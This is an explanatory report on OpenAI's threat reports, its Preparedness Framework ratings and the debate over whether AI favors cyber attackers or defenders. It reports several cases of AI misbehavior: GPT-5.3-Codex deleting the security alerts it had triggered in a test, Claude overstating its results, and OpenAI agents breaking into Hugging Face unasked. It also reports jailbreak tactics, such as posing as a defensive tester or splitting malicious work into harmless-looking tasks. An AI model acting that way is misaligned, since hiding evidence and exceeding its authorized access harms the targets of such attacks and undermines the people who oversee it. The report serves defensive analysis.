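# OpenAI's threat reports and its view on whether AI favors cyber attackers or defenders

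## What does OpenAI say about AI and the balance between attackers and defenders?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has argued since 2023 that AI can help the people who defend computer systems more than the people who attack them. It has kept this view while publishing two years of reports on hackers who used its models, warning in December 2025 that its coming models could pose a high cybersecurity risk, and releasing a model in September 2026 that met the highest risk level in its own rules. Debate about the attacker-defender balance (called the "offense-defense balance" in the academic literature) is older than modern AI. The question is whether a change in technology makes it easier, on the whole, to break into computer systems or to protect them.

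Much of the argument concerns software flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a program do what its owner does not allow. For example, a web server might fail to check the length of the messages it receives, so that an overlong message spills into memory and overwrites the server's own instructions. An exploit is the working code or method that uses the flaw. A vulnerability is called a zero-day as long as the software's maker does not know about it and so has no fix for it. Once the maker finds out, it usually releases a patch, an update that removes the flaw, and lists the vulnerability under its own number in the public CVE register. Attackers can still use the flaw after that, because a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it and also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was. In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now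 to 2027*, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put the time between disclosure and exploitation at days and expected AI to shorten it further.

Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws in software. Both read code, guess where its author made a mistake and test the guess, and defenders often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Their work differs only after that, when attackers break in and defenders fix the flaw. A request to an AI model may reveal only the shared part of this work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in a repair or an attack. Researchers who want to know how much a model matters to either side therefore ask about uplift, which is what a person can do with the model beyond what they could do with other available tools.

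The traditional view is that attackers have the advantage, because they need only one way in and defenders must close them all. If a network has 100 possible entry points, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being secure, the chance that all of them are secure is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that most modern software has many vulnerabilities and that nobody can practically find and fix them all. Defenders instead fix the worst flaws and hope the rest are hard enough to find. They also use several layers of protection, so that an intruder who gets past one meets another, a practice called defense in depth.

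### The Cybersecurity Grant Program, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI first backed its view with money in June 2023, when it announced a $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program. It would award the money in increments of $10,000, as cash, credits for its models, or an equivalent. OpenAI wanted AI to benefit defenders "first and most", and it also wanted ways to measure the cybersecurity capabilities of AI models and better public discussion of the subject. It excluded offensive projects. Its suggestions to applicants included automatic patching, better scheduling of updates, and translating existing code into memory-safe languages, which prevent the kind of memory overflow described above.

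The announcement also disputed the axiom that defenders must be right every time while attackers need to be right only once. OpenAI granted that attackers may face fewer constraints, but said defenders have something more valuable, which is coordination towards the common goal of keeping people safe. This argument is weak because criminals coordinate too, and a shared goal does not itself fix vulnerable systems. Withers makes a similar but stronger argument that defenders can pool threat information and data for training AI systems, while attackers often cannot because they have to work in secret.

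OpenAI had received more than 600 applications to its Cybersecurity Grant Program by June 2024, and *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) described eight of the projects the program supported. Researchers at Boston University were trying to improve language models' ability to detect and fix vulnerabilities in code. A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz was designing agents, AI programs that act on their own, to respond to intruders in a network. Three of the eight projects concerned the security of AI models themselves, including David Wagner's work at Berkeley on prompt injection, in which planted instructions hijack a model that reads them. The program excluded offensive work but supported the use of attackers' skills for defense. For example, a team at MIT was testing agents on capture-the-flag exercises, where the task is to discover vulnerabilities,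 and automating parts of red-teaming, the staging of mock attacks.

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reported that the program had now received over a thousand applications and funded 28 research initiatives, and it put software patching first in a new list of priorities. Neither update gives the number of flaws the grantees fixed or attacks they stopped. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $10 million to the program, ten times the original fund, but all of it in credits for its own models. It now wanted teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure, so the emphasis had moved from research towards repair. OpenAI sells the models and security tools built on them, so it gains if defenders conclude that they cannot keep up without AI.

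### The Action Plan of April 2026

OpenAI states its position most fully in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an Action Plan with a foreword signed by Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy. The company favors what it calls "controlled acceleration", which means giving vetted defenders wide access, with stricter checks for more powerful models. It opposes the idea that the most capable models are too dangerous for broad defensive use and should go only to a very small number of approved partners.

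1. Attack and defense draw on the same AI capabilities.
2. These capabilities will spread beyond the leading American labs, and will "almost certainly" become available around the world.
3. AI companies and governments can equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt.
4. So AI can favor defense, if the United States and its allies act quickly and responsibly.

OpenAI writes that it is "confident that advanced AI can shift the balance toward defense", but its next sentence begins with a condition, "If we move quickly and responsibly". Elsewhere in the plan, the company treats the outcome as open and asks whether democratic societies can turn a "temporary capability lead" into a lasting advantage before malicious actors catch up. It recommends a head start for defenders as the best way to reduce national risk, but gives no evidence that anyone can achieve one. It also doesn't say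 when defenders should be ahead or how to measure whether they are. OpenAI is therefore setting a goal and claiming that a shift toward defense is possible, and a bad year for defenders would not refute that claim.

### Whether the same skill brings the same benefit

Independent analysts largely accept that attack and defense share capabilities, but several doubt that both sides benefit equally. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, starts from a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that the attacker's problems are all technical and the defender's are all political. Martin (2026) reported the rest of the case in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Automated tools do well with exploits because an exploit either works or fails, which gives them a clear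 signal. Defensive work often has no such signal, and it happens on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access for a whole company and do the damage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it.

Lohn (2025) had made a similar point by looking at AI development in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Defenders have many simple tasks that they must perform without error, such as changing settings and writing patches. Attackers care less about errors and more about novelty, and AI developers earn more praise for new abilities than for consistency. Withers adds that computers can often automatically score attempts to find and exploit flaws, which makes these tasks good for training AI models.

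Withers himself, however, judges that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, because it detects intrusions at the speed of automated attacks and monitors networks too large for human staff. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC, describes how AI can harden systems, improve threat detection and automate the response. It also refers to helping defenders "retain" an advantage, which implies that Chismon's colleagues, too, assumed defenders were already ahead.

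### How fast the capabilities spread

OpenAI's prediction that strong models will spread has held up well. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, cited research in which cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reproduced many of the vulnerability discoveries made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The agency concluded that it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors are many months behind the best models. Falling prices also support the prediction. Withers calculates that the cost of using a model of any given ability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020.

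This success complicates the rest of OpenAI's argument, which depends on the capabilities spreading fast enough that withholding them is futile, but slowly enough to give defenders a useful head start. If they spread in well under a year, defenders have little time to make repairs.

Even with equal access to AI, defenders may have to spend more than attackers. The best results increasingly come from running a model for longer, which costs more. Suppose a thorough check of one program costs $1,000. A company with 5,000 programs would pay $5 million to check them all, and would have to pay again as the code changed, while an attacker could pick three promising ones for $3,000. Withers sees this as one way the present benefit to defenders could reverse. He gives such dangers more space because they would do great harm if they came true, and does not claim that the evidence for them is stronger.

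### Whether defenders can get ahead

Finding flaws faster helps only if someone fixes them. Lohn notes that many updates require a restart, so administrators already struggle to install them promptly, and that faster discovery gives them more to install. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that in May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates.

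Some systems will never get a fix, because the maker has stopped supporting them or the owner cannot risk a change. "We all have systems we can't patch," the NCSC's Chichester said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. By November the agency was blaming "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed, in the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), and its head expected AI attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. OpenAI's plan also lists aging systems, inconsistent patching and insecure design among the weaknesses that attackers already use.

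OpenAI concedes that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run advanced security models, and it proposes to reach them through intermediaries such as security vendors. In 2025, the NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for defense by 2027, and expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace and a large number that do not. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organizations that lag in technology, identifies the scarcity of skilled attackers as a protection these organizations stand to lose. It cites 2017 research in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. A small water utility may have been safe largely because nobody with that skill had three weeks to spend on it. AI can do that work for attackers, while the utility still has no security staff.

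Defenders have advantages that attackers cannot copy. A company that writes closed-source software has the source code, while an outsider must work backwards from the finished program, a slow job that Lohn expects AI to speed up. With open-source software, both sides can read the code. The company can also look for flaws before release, when fixing them requires no downtime and customers don't have to install anything. Some vendors have had a similar head start with products already in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* described how they used models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview to fix their products while the public had no access to those models. Defenders also design the systems that attackers must get through. They can slow down suspicious connections or require human confirmation before anyone deletes critical files, which slows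 attackers with little inconvenience to the defenders.

Lohn also considered layered defenses promising in May 2025. By December, after hackers had used Anthropic's AI in an attack, he was warning of a breakdown of defense in depth against adaptive attackers operating at scale. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes his article. If an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of four independent layers, one attempt in 10,000 will succeed on average. That is excellent protection against people, but much weaker against software that can easily make 10,000 attempts.

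Events in 2026 offer some support for each side. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and by late September observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks, Martin reported. This is consistent with OpenAI's argument, but customers may not have installed the patches yet, and attacks may follow with a delay. When an AI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company detected it almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents, though only after the model had gained access, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*.

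A commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, predicts a period of vulnerability followed by a new equilibrium, as happened in the 2000s when defenders also adopted easy hacking tools such as Metasploit. The outcome may also differ by target. An analysis in Lawfare argues that AI changes least when states attack large, well-funded organizations, partly because their defensive systems have more data to learn from. If so, AI could shift the balance toward defenders at a bank and toward attackers at a school in the same year. CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects of AI and rejects a single answer for the whole field.

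Defenders now have to move faster to meet OpenAI's condition. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI has built, which has no planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. An organization that has to schedule downtime for every update cannot patch that quickly just by using a better bug-finder. For such cases, Lohn proposed public funding for live patching, which repairs a system while it runs.

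## What did OpenAI's threat reports find about how attackers use AI?

Hackers used OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025 mostly for ordinary work such as looking things up, translating, fixing code and drafting emails to trick their targets. OpenAI closed their accounts and described the cases in a series of public threat reports. It concluded each time that its models had given the hackers little or nothing they could not have got elsewhere. Five reports from February 2024 to October 2025 contain fourteen hacking cases, if each group in the first report counts as one case. The series also covers scams and influence operations, which are attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them.

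### How a case gets into a report

Outside tips led OpenAI to most of the early hacking cases, including all three in its *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) and the one in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). In June 2025, OpenAI reported a Russian-speaking malware author whom its own abuse detection had caught.

Once investigators have a lead, they look for other accounts that share the same internet infrastructure, and they read the users' prompts and the model's replies. They use ChatGPT to translate, sort and summarize these conversations, which OpenAI says has cut some steps from days to minutes. The company then bans the accounts and usually shares technical traces, such as the web addresses the hackers used, with other companies.

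The write-up covers who is probably behind the accounts (the actor), how they operated (the behavior), and what text and code OpenAI's models produced (the "completions"). OpenAI then judges the impact. For influence operations, it uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 depending on how far the material spreads. It uses no such scale for hacking, and instead considers how much the model helped beyond what public sources and tools without AI already offer.

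### Five state-affiliated groups in February 2024

OpenAI worked with Microsoft on its first threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), which describes five groups whose accounts OpenAI had closed. North Korea's Emerald Sleet looked for experts on defense in the Asia-Pacific region and drafted text it could use in phishing (sending fraudulent messages). Russia's Forest Blizzard researched satellite communications and radar imaging. Iran's Crimson Sandstorm asked about common ways malware evades detection. China's Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon researched companies and intelligence agencies, translated technical papers and got help with code.

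OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious work beyond what public tools without AI could already do. Earlier tests with outside security experts had led to the same conclusion. But OpenAI described each group in a single sentence and left the technical detail to a Microsoft post published the same day.

### SweetSpecter and the other cases of October 2024

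Between January and October 2024, OpenAI disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks. It described three hacking groups in detail.

One of the attackers was SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group that emerged in 2023. In May 2024, a source warned OpenAI that the group was sending malicious emails to the company's employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support and attached a file that would have installed software for controlling the victim's computer. OpenAI's security systems stopped the emails before they reached work inboxes. OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the campaign and found ChatGPT accounts that were using it too.

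According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), these accounts asked about known vulnerabilities, website software popular abroad, and ways to attack the infrastructure of a well-known car manufacturer. They also asked for help debugging their code, including code that sent text messages automatically. They asked what themes would interest government employees, and had the model write variations of a job recruitment message they already had.

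Most of this help was available without AI. The CVE register and security companies' articles describe known vulnerabilities, programmers answer debugging questions on public forums, and anyone with good English can reword a recruitment message. OpenAI therefore judged that its models did not appear to have given the group any new capabilities. That judgment is reasonable, but it leaves open how much time the group saved. SweetSpecter was also attacking governments around the world, but OpenAI's account of the impact covers only the emails to its own staff.

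CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacks the controllers that run industrial equipment. Its attacks included one on the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023 and one that disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days that December. Such campaigns often rely on default passwords or well-documented vulnerabilities. The group asked ChatGPT for default passwords, lists of electricity companies in Jordan and help with scripts. OpenAI observed that attackers would once have found much of this through a search engine, which supports its finding that the gain was small. But a group that can disrupt water services with default passwords could do more harm just by finding targets faster, even without new abilities.

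The third group, the Iranian STORM-0817, was still building its malware when OpenAI caught it. The group wanted help with fairly basic Android spyware and with a tool for collecting the followers of Instagram accounts. It appears to have tested the tool on an Iranian journalist critical of the government.

From these cases, OpenAI concluded that threat actors (its term for the people and groups behind attacks, scams and covert campaigns) were experimenting with its models. It had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in their ability to create substantially new malware. This was consistent with its assessment of GPT-4o, its main model at the time, under the Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating dangerous capabilities.

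### Old methods at higher speed in 2025

The only hacking case in OpenAI's February 2025 report involved accounts with possible links to North Korea. Some behaved like Emerald Sleet, a group OpenAI had banned a year earlier. The users wanted help with publicly available tools for guessing passwords and controlling computers remotely, and with phishing messages aimed at cryptocurrency investors. OpenAI reported that its models either refused or offered nothing new.

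OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes ten cases, two of them about hacking. In one, which OpenAI named ScopeCreep, a Russian-speaking developer hid malware in a copy of a popular tool for video gamers. The developer used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement, then abandoned the account and opened another. OpenAI judged that the developer wanted to speed up development and that the malware's features were not particularly novel. It saw no sign that the malware had spread widely. The other case involved accounts that shared infrastructure with two Chinese groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. The accounts' users changed scripts, set up servers and gathered public information about American military networks.

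In October 2025 OpenAI published another report under the same title. It had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, including those behind scams and influence operations. The hacking cases in this report were a Russian-speaking malware developer, a cluster of Korean-language accounts, and Chinese-language accounts that wrote phishing emails and developed malware. OpenAI wrote on its website that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". It found no new tactics and no evidence that its models had provided novel offensive capabilities.

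OpenAI describes this speed most clearly in the Chinese-language case. The group worked in Chinese, English and Japanese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. It asked ChatGPT to adjust the tone of its emails and use the right regional terms. According to OpenAI, the group wrote more fluently, produced routine code faster and fixed failures faster. It still left implausible contact details in its email signatures, and its programming was competent but unsophisticated.

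The Russian-speaking developer's case shows a limit of refusals. OpenAI's models refused direct requests for malicious code, so the developer asked for components that have legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and looks for patterns across a user's behavior instead of relying on single requests.

The news report *Evolution, not revolution* quotes Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, summing up the findings as "new tools to do the same old job". He said the company had called this "evolution, not revolution" a year earlier and still held that view.

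In a rare comparison of misuse with protection, OpenAI also estimates in the October report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. The estimate counts uses, not money lost or saved. A scammer may send one message to thousands of people, while a question about a scam protects mainly the person who asks it.

### What OpenAI can see

Hackers who use ChatGPT show OpenAI part of their work. The suspected North Korean accounts revealed web addresses that hosted malware unknown to security companies. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several companies' products now detect the malware. ScopeCreep's author pasted error messages into ChatGPT, which helped OpenAI find the operation early and have the malicious download removed. Defenders get these benefits only when attackers use a model whose owner can monitor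 them.

Many attackers also use other models. One account in the February 2025 report was debugging a social media monitoring tool that ran on Meta's open-weight model Llama. Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda asked for help installing models such as DeepSeek on their own machines. Because attackers use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them, Nimmo said in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

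OpenAI can miss what attackers do without its models, as a case from February 2026 shows. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The campaign seems to have gone ahead without OpenAI's model, which OpenAI learned only because the user later returned to have ChatGPT edit status reports.

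The cases are also a poor sample. Fourteen in twenty months is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. It probably catches careless hackers more easily than careful ones. It can rarely check what happened outside its service, where the break-ins take place. In the Korean-language case, it found no evidence that its models had written the malware used in related attacks, but it could not rule out that the same people had used them while preparing those attacks. So although OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave attackers new capabilities, this falls well short of showing that they didn't. OpenAI is also judging its own product and has an interest in finding that it did little harm.

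### The reports of 2026

The hacking cases seem to stop after October 2025. The February 2026 report covers romance scams, fake law firms and influence operations, and its contents page lists no hacking cases. One title mentions China's "cyber special operations", but these were covert efforts to silence critics at home and abroad.

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. One spread the claim that data centers were raising families' electricity prices. In August, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*). Later that month, it banned Russian accounts that had promoted a dubious think tank (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin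 content*). In October, it described Russian and Iranian influence operations. The Russians ran a fake research center whose Latin American staff apparently did not know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

OpenAI's September 30 report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes something closer to a security incident. Distillation means using one model's outputs to train another. The operators manipulated their exchanges with OpenAI's models to extract internal reasoning that the company hides from users, but they did not break its encryption or get into a database. The campaign still matters for hacking because people who copy a model's abilities can use them where OpenAI cannot monitor their use.

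The nine posts from August 4 to September 30 on OpenAI's *Security* news page cover this campaign, OpenAI's programs for defenders, its models' cyber capabilities and incidents involving those models. None of the titles announces a case of outside hackers using ChatGPT. Hackers may have moved to other models or become better at hiding, or OpenAI may now share such cases privately. The published finding that hackers gain little is based on models from 2025 and earlier, and OpenAI's later models are far better at hacking.

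### Why speed and volume matter

OpenAI judges hacking cases by whether the AI's help was new, and most hacking knowledge is already public. A model could therefore halve the time a group needs for every attack without providing a "novel capability".

Suppose a group writes 20 tailored phishing emails a day and one in 200 succeeds, so it gets one victim every ten days. If a model lets the same people write 400 emails a day of the same quality, they get two victims a day, which is twenty times as many.

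OpenAI's scam cases suggest that this already happens in fraud. A Cambodian network in the February 2026 report ran a romance scam, a type of fraud much older than AI, using a chatbot and human operators to pose as a dating service for Indonesian men. The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

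But more output does not always bring more success. In the same report, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to how popular the posting accounts were. Hackers may face similar limits, since writing a program quickly helps little if they cannot get it onto a victim's computer.

### What Anthropic and Google found

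In November 2025 Anthropic reported a much more serious case than any in OpenAI's series. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organizations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The hackers had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless.

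Outside security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let others check it, and its percentage of "work" is hard to interpret because it didn't explain how it measured this. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. These doubts are more about how independent and effective the AI was than about whether the campaign took place.

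The hackers relied largely on ordinary, publicly available tools, so their campaign might not have counted as a novel capability under OpenAI's test either. What changed was how few people the campaign needed. Anthropic had detected it in mid-September, a few weeks before OpenAI reported no new tactics among its own users. Both findings can be true, because each company sees only its own customers. OpenAI had also seen an early sign of this way of working. Its June 2025 report describes a China-linked user who was researching how to have a model read the results of a network scan, suggest the next step and repeat the process.

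Google's findings changed in a similar way. In January 2025 it reported that hackers used its Gemini models to work faster but had not developed new capabilities with them. That November it described malware that queries a language model while running. Russian military hackers had used one such program against Ukraine, and it queried Qwen, an open Chinese model. OpenAI had banned the same group, which Google calls APT28 and Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, in February 2024 after the hackers asked for help with scripts and satellite research.

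By September 2026, researchers had used Claude to break into OpenAI in under 72 hours (Bradbury, 2026, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*). The researchers were skilled, so their success does not show what an average criminal can do. But when SweetSpecter tried to get into OpenAI two years earlier, its emails never reached a work inbox.

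## Why did OpenAI warn of high cybersecurity risk, and what happened next?

On December 10, 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models could reach a High level of cybersecurity capability, the lower of the two levels that call for special safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. Two months earlier, it had reported finding no evidence that its models gave hackers new abilities. The warning, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), relied mainly on scores in capture-the-flag exercises. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming, scored 76 percent in November.

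OpenAI expected the rise to continue and said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. It promised that it would train its models to refuse clear abuse, would block suspicious activity or pass it to weaker models, and would have outside experts attack its safeguards. It conceded that no system could prevent all misuse without severely hampering defensive work. OpenAI had given a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025 and released a model it rated High for that risk a month later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

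### What the scores measure

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI used public challenges that its in-house expert judged to need professional-level skill. The model worked on a Linux computer with common hacking tools. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI says it ran the model 16 times on each challenge and calculated pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds.

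An unreliable model can do well on this measure. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twelve succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent. Such a model is useful to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but much less useful if the first failure sets off an alarm.

The exercises also have a path to the flag that their designers planned. OpenAI acknowledges that they don't test whether a model can run a long campaign, deceive employees or adapt when defenders respond.

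OpenAI did not explain in its warning how it obtained either score. The company had replaced its set of challenges in July 2025, before it published results for either model, so easier challenges probably do not explain the rise. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could use "compaction", which lets a model keep working after it has reached the limit on how much text it can handle at once. OpenAI credits this with improving the results. The scores compare a general model with a programming model that could use compaction on long tasks. This is a fair comparison of what users could get, but two scores are a weak basis for predicting a trend.

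GPT-5 could also do much better under other conditions. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade Research, entered it in elite capture-the-flag competitions, and in one of the year's hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93 percent of the human participants. Hacking ability may therefore have improved less in three months than the jump from 27 to 76 percent suggests.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still improved on GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests on a "cyber range", an imitation computer network in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. It passed all four scenarios for which OpenAI reported results for both models, while GPT-5 failed all four.

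### Why the threat reports can also be right

OpenAI's warning was about what its models could do, while its threat reports describe what the users it caught had done. OpenAI tests capabilities by trying to get the most out of a model, using the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses, whereas the hackers in the threat reports often met refusals. A model may be capable of an attack that no known user has attempted with it, and a high test score does not show that real attacks have become more successful.

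OpenAI published its last hacking cases in October 2025, before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, an outside company, Pattern Labs, had tested that model in the summer and concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. That conclusion fits what OpenAI found in October.

### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High model as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" and gives two ways a model could do this. The December warning describes High differently. A model reaches Critical, the higher level, by meeting either of two conditions. A "hardened" system is one its owner has set up to resist attack.

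| Level and source | One way to qualify | Another way to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| High, in the framework | Automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| High, in the December warning | Developing working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely | Giving meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites that aim at real-world effects |
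| Critical, in the framework | Finding zero-days and turning them into working exploits, at every level of severity and with no human help, across many critical systems that are hardened and in actual use | Devising and carrying out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only "a high level desired goal" |

The December wording is broader in one respect, because a model could qualify by helping a human attacker without automating anything. This partly addresses a complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 rules, that the High definition was vague and that AI might massively strengthen human hackers before it automated their work. The commentary also called the Critical threshold extremely high.

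The framework covers severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and, for a Critical model, during development as well. The framework warns that High capabilities "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance" by automating existing attacks and increasing their number. OpenAI's confidence that AI can favor defenders therefore depends partly on its safeguards.

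### The High models of 2026

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not get a High rating, despite its score of 76 percent. For that rating, OpenAI required a model to pass three tests: capture-the-flag, the cyber range and CVE-Bench, in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was too inconsistent on CVE-Bench. Consistency matters to an attacker working at scale because even occasional mistakes can expose the operation.

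GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on February 5, OpenAI said it would treat the model as High. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model deserved the rating but could not rule it out. The capture-the-flag result had not improved since GPT-5.2-Codex, and the CVE-Bench score had risen only from 87 to 90 percent. The main gain was on the cyber range, where the model passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor. In one scenario, it found a key in a log and used it to delete the security alerts it had triggered. OpenAI then closed this unintended route, and the model failed the scenario.

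Independent tests showed a less clear advance. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, measured a 72 percent success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 75 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, though it ran the two models with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. These results support OpenAI's description of its rating as a precaution. A watchdog group nonetheless accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly a California law, by releasing the model. OpenAI disputed this, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

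In March, OpenAI applied High safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, for the first time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Its successor, GPT-5.5, did well in tests by Britain's AISI. It completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company's network, in two of ten attempts. Only Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it before. No model had yet completed AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI attributed GPT-5.5's results to broad improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding, The Decoder reported. If that is right, AI companies will keep producing models that are better at hacking, even when they aren't trying to.

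OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed in July. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already had access and someone directed it to do so. Real company networks are larger and more complicated than the simulation.

OpenAI rated all three models High. To check whether Sol might be Critical, the company had it search for flaws in widely used, hardened software for days at a time. Sol found promising leads and built parts of exploits, but it never produced a complete, working exploit. It struggled most with judging which leads deserved more work. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It said this gave defenders an opportunity that might narrow as models improved.

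By then, capture-the-flag scores had become much less useful as a warning sign. OpenAI had put together 63 harder challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, but Sol scored 96.7 percent on them.

### Astra, the first Critical model

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. No malicious user had asked them to, so OpenAI could not have prevented the breach by vetting customers or banning hackers.

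On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the break-in. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. The company was also monitoring models' reasoning and actions during more of its research. This monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

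OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with Sol:

| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware (run by Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long, multi-stage attacks (run by Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench: attacks on software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
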